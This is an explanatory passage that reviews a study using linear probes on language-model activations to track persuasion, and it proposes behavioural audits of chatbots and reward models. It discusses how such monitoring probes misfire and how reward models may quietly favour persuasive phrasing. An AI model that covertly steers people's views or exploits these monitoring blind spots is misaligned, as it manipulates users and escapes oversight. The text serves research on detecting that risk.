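Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, used linear probes to follow persuasion as a conversation unfolds. Each probe takes a model's activations h and calculates

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The team trained separate probes for whether the listener had been persuaded, the listener's personality, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. About 100 invented conversations of each type were enough to train the probes.

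In conversations where one person asked another to give to charity, the probe for successful persuasion was most accurate around the middle, when people usually said whether they would donate. In one failed attempt, its score dropped sharply when the listener refused, then rose again when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!" The probe seems to respond to signs of agreement in the listener's words, and it misclassifies politeness as success.

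The strategy probe measures something closer to what the persuader is doing, but its categories are vague. GPT-4 and a human reader agreed only moderately on which strategy a passage used. "Appeal to credibility" also covers both good and bad appeals, so a reader would learn little about the persuader's skill from seeing that entry in a log, just as they would learn little about a chess player's skill from being told that the player is attacking.

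More importantly, the activations came from a small Llama model that was reading the conversations, not from the persuader. In the charity conversations, the persuader was a person. The probes therefore show that a model can represent how someone else's attempt at persuasion is going. To learn how a model persuades, researchers would have to read its own activations before it replies, change its representation of the listener, and measure whether its replies then persuade people less. If they didn't, the skill would probably depend on something other than that representation.

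Researchers can learn a good deal about persuasion without looking inside the model, because everything that persuades the reader is in the text. Velez and colleagues therefore propose that independent auditors put the same questions to a chatbot repeatedly and watch for replies that become more political. The same approach could reveal some of the choices that a log would miss. When a reward model picks one of 12 replies, all 12 may look equally innocent, and nobody reading the chosen one could tell why it was picked. But an auditor who could run the system with and without the reward model could collect thousands of replies each way and find out which kinds of phrase the reward model makes more common. An experiment on people could then test which of those kinds of phrase are persuasive.
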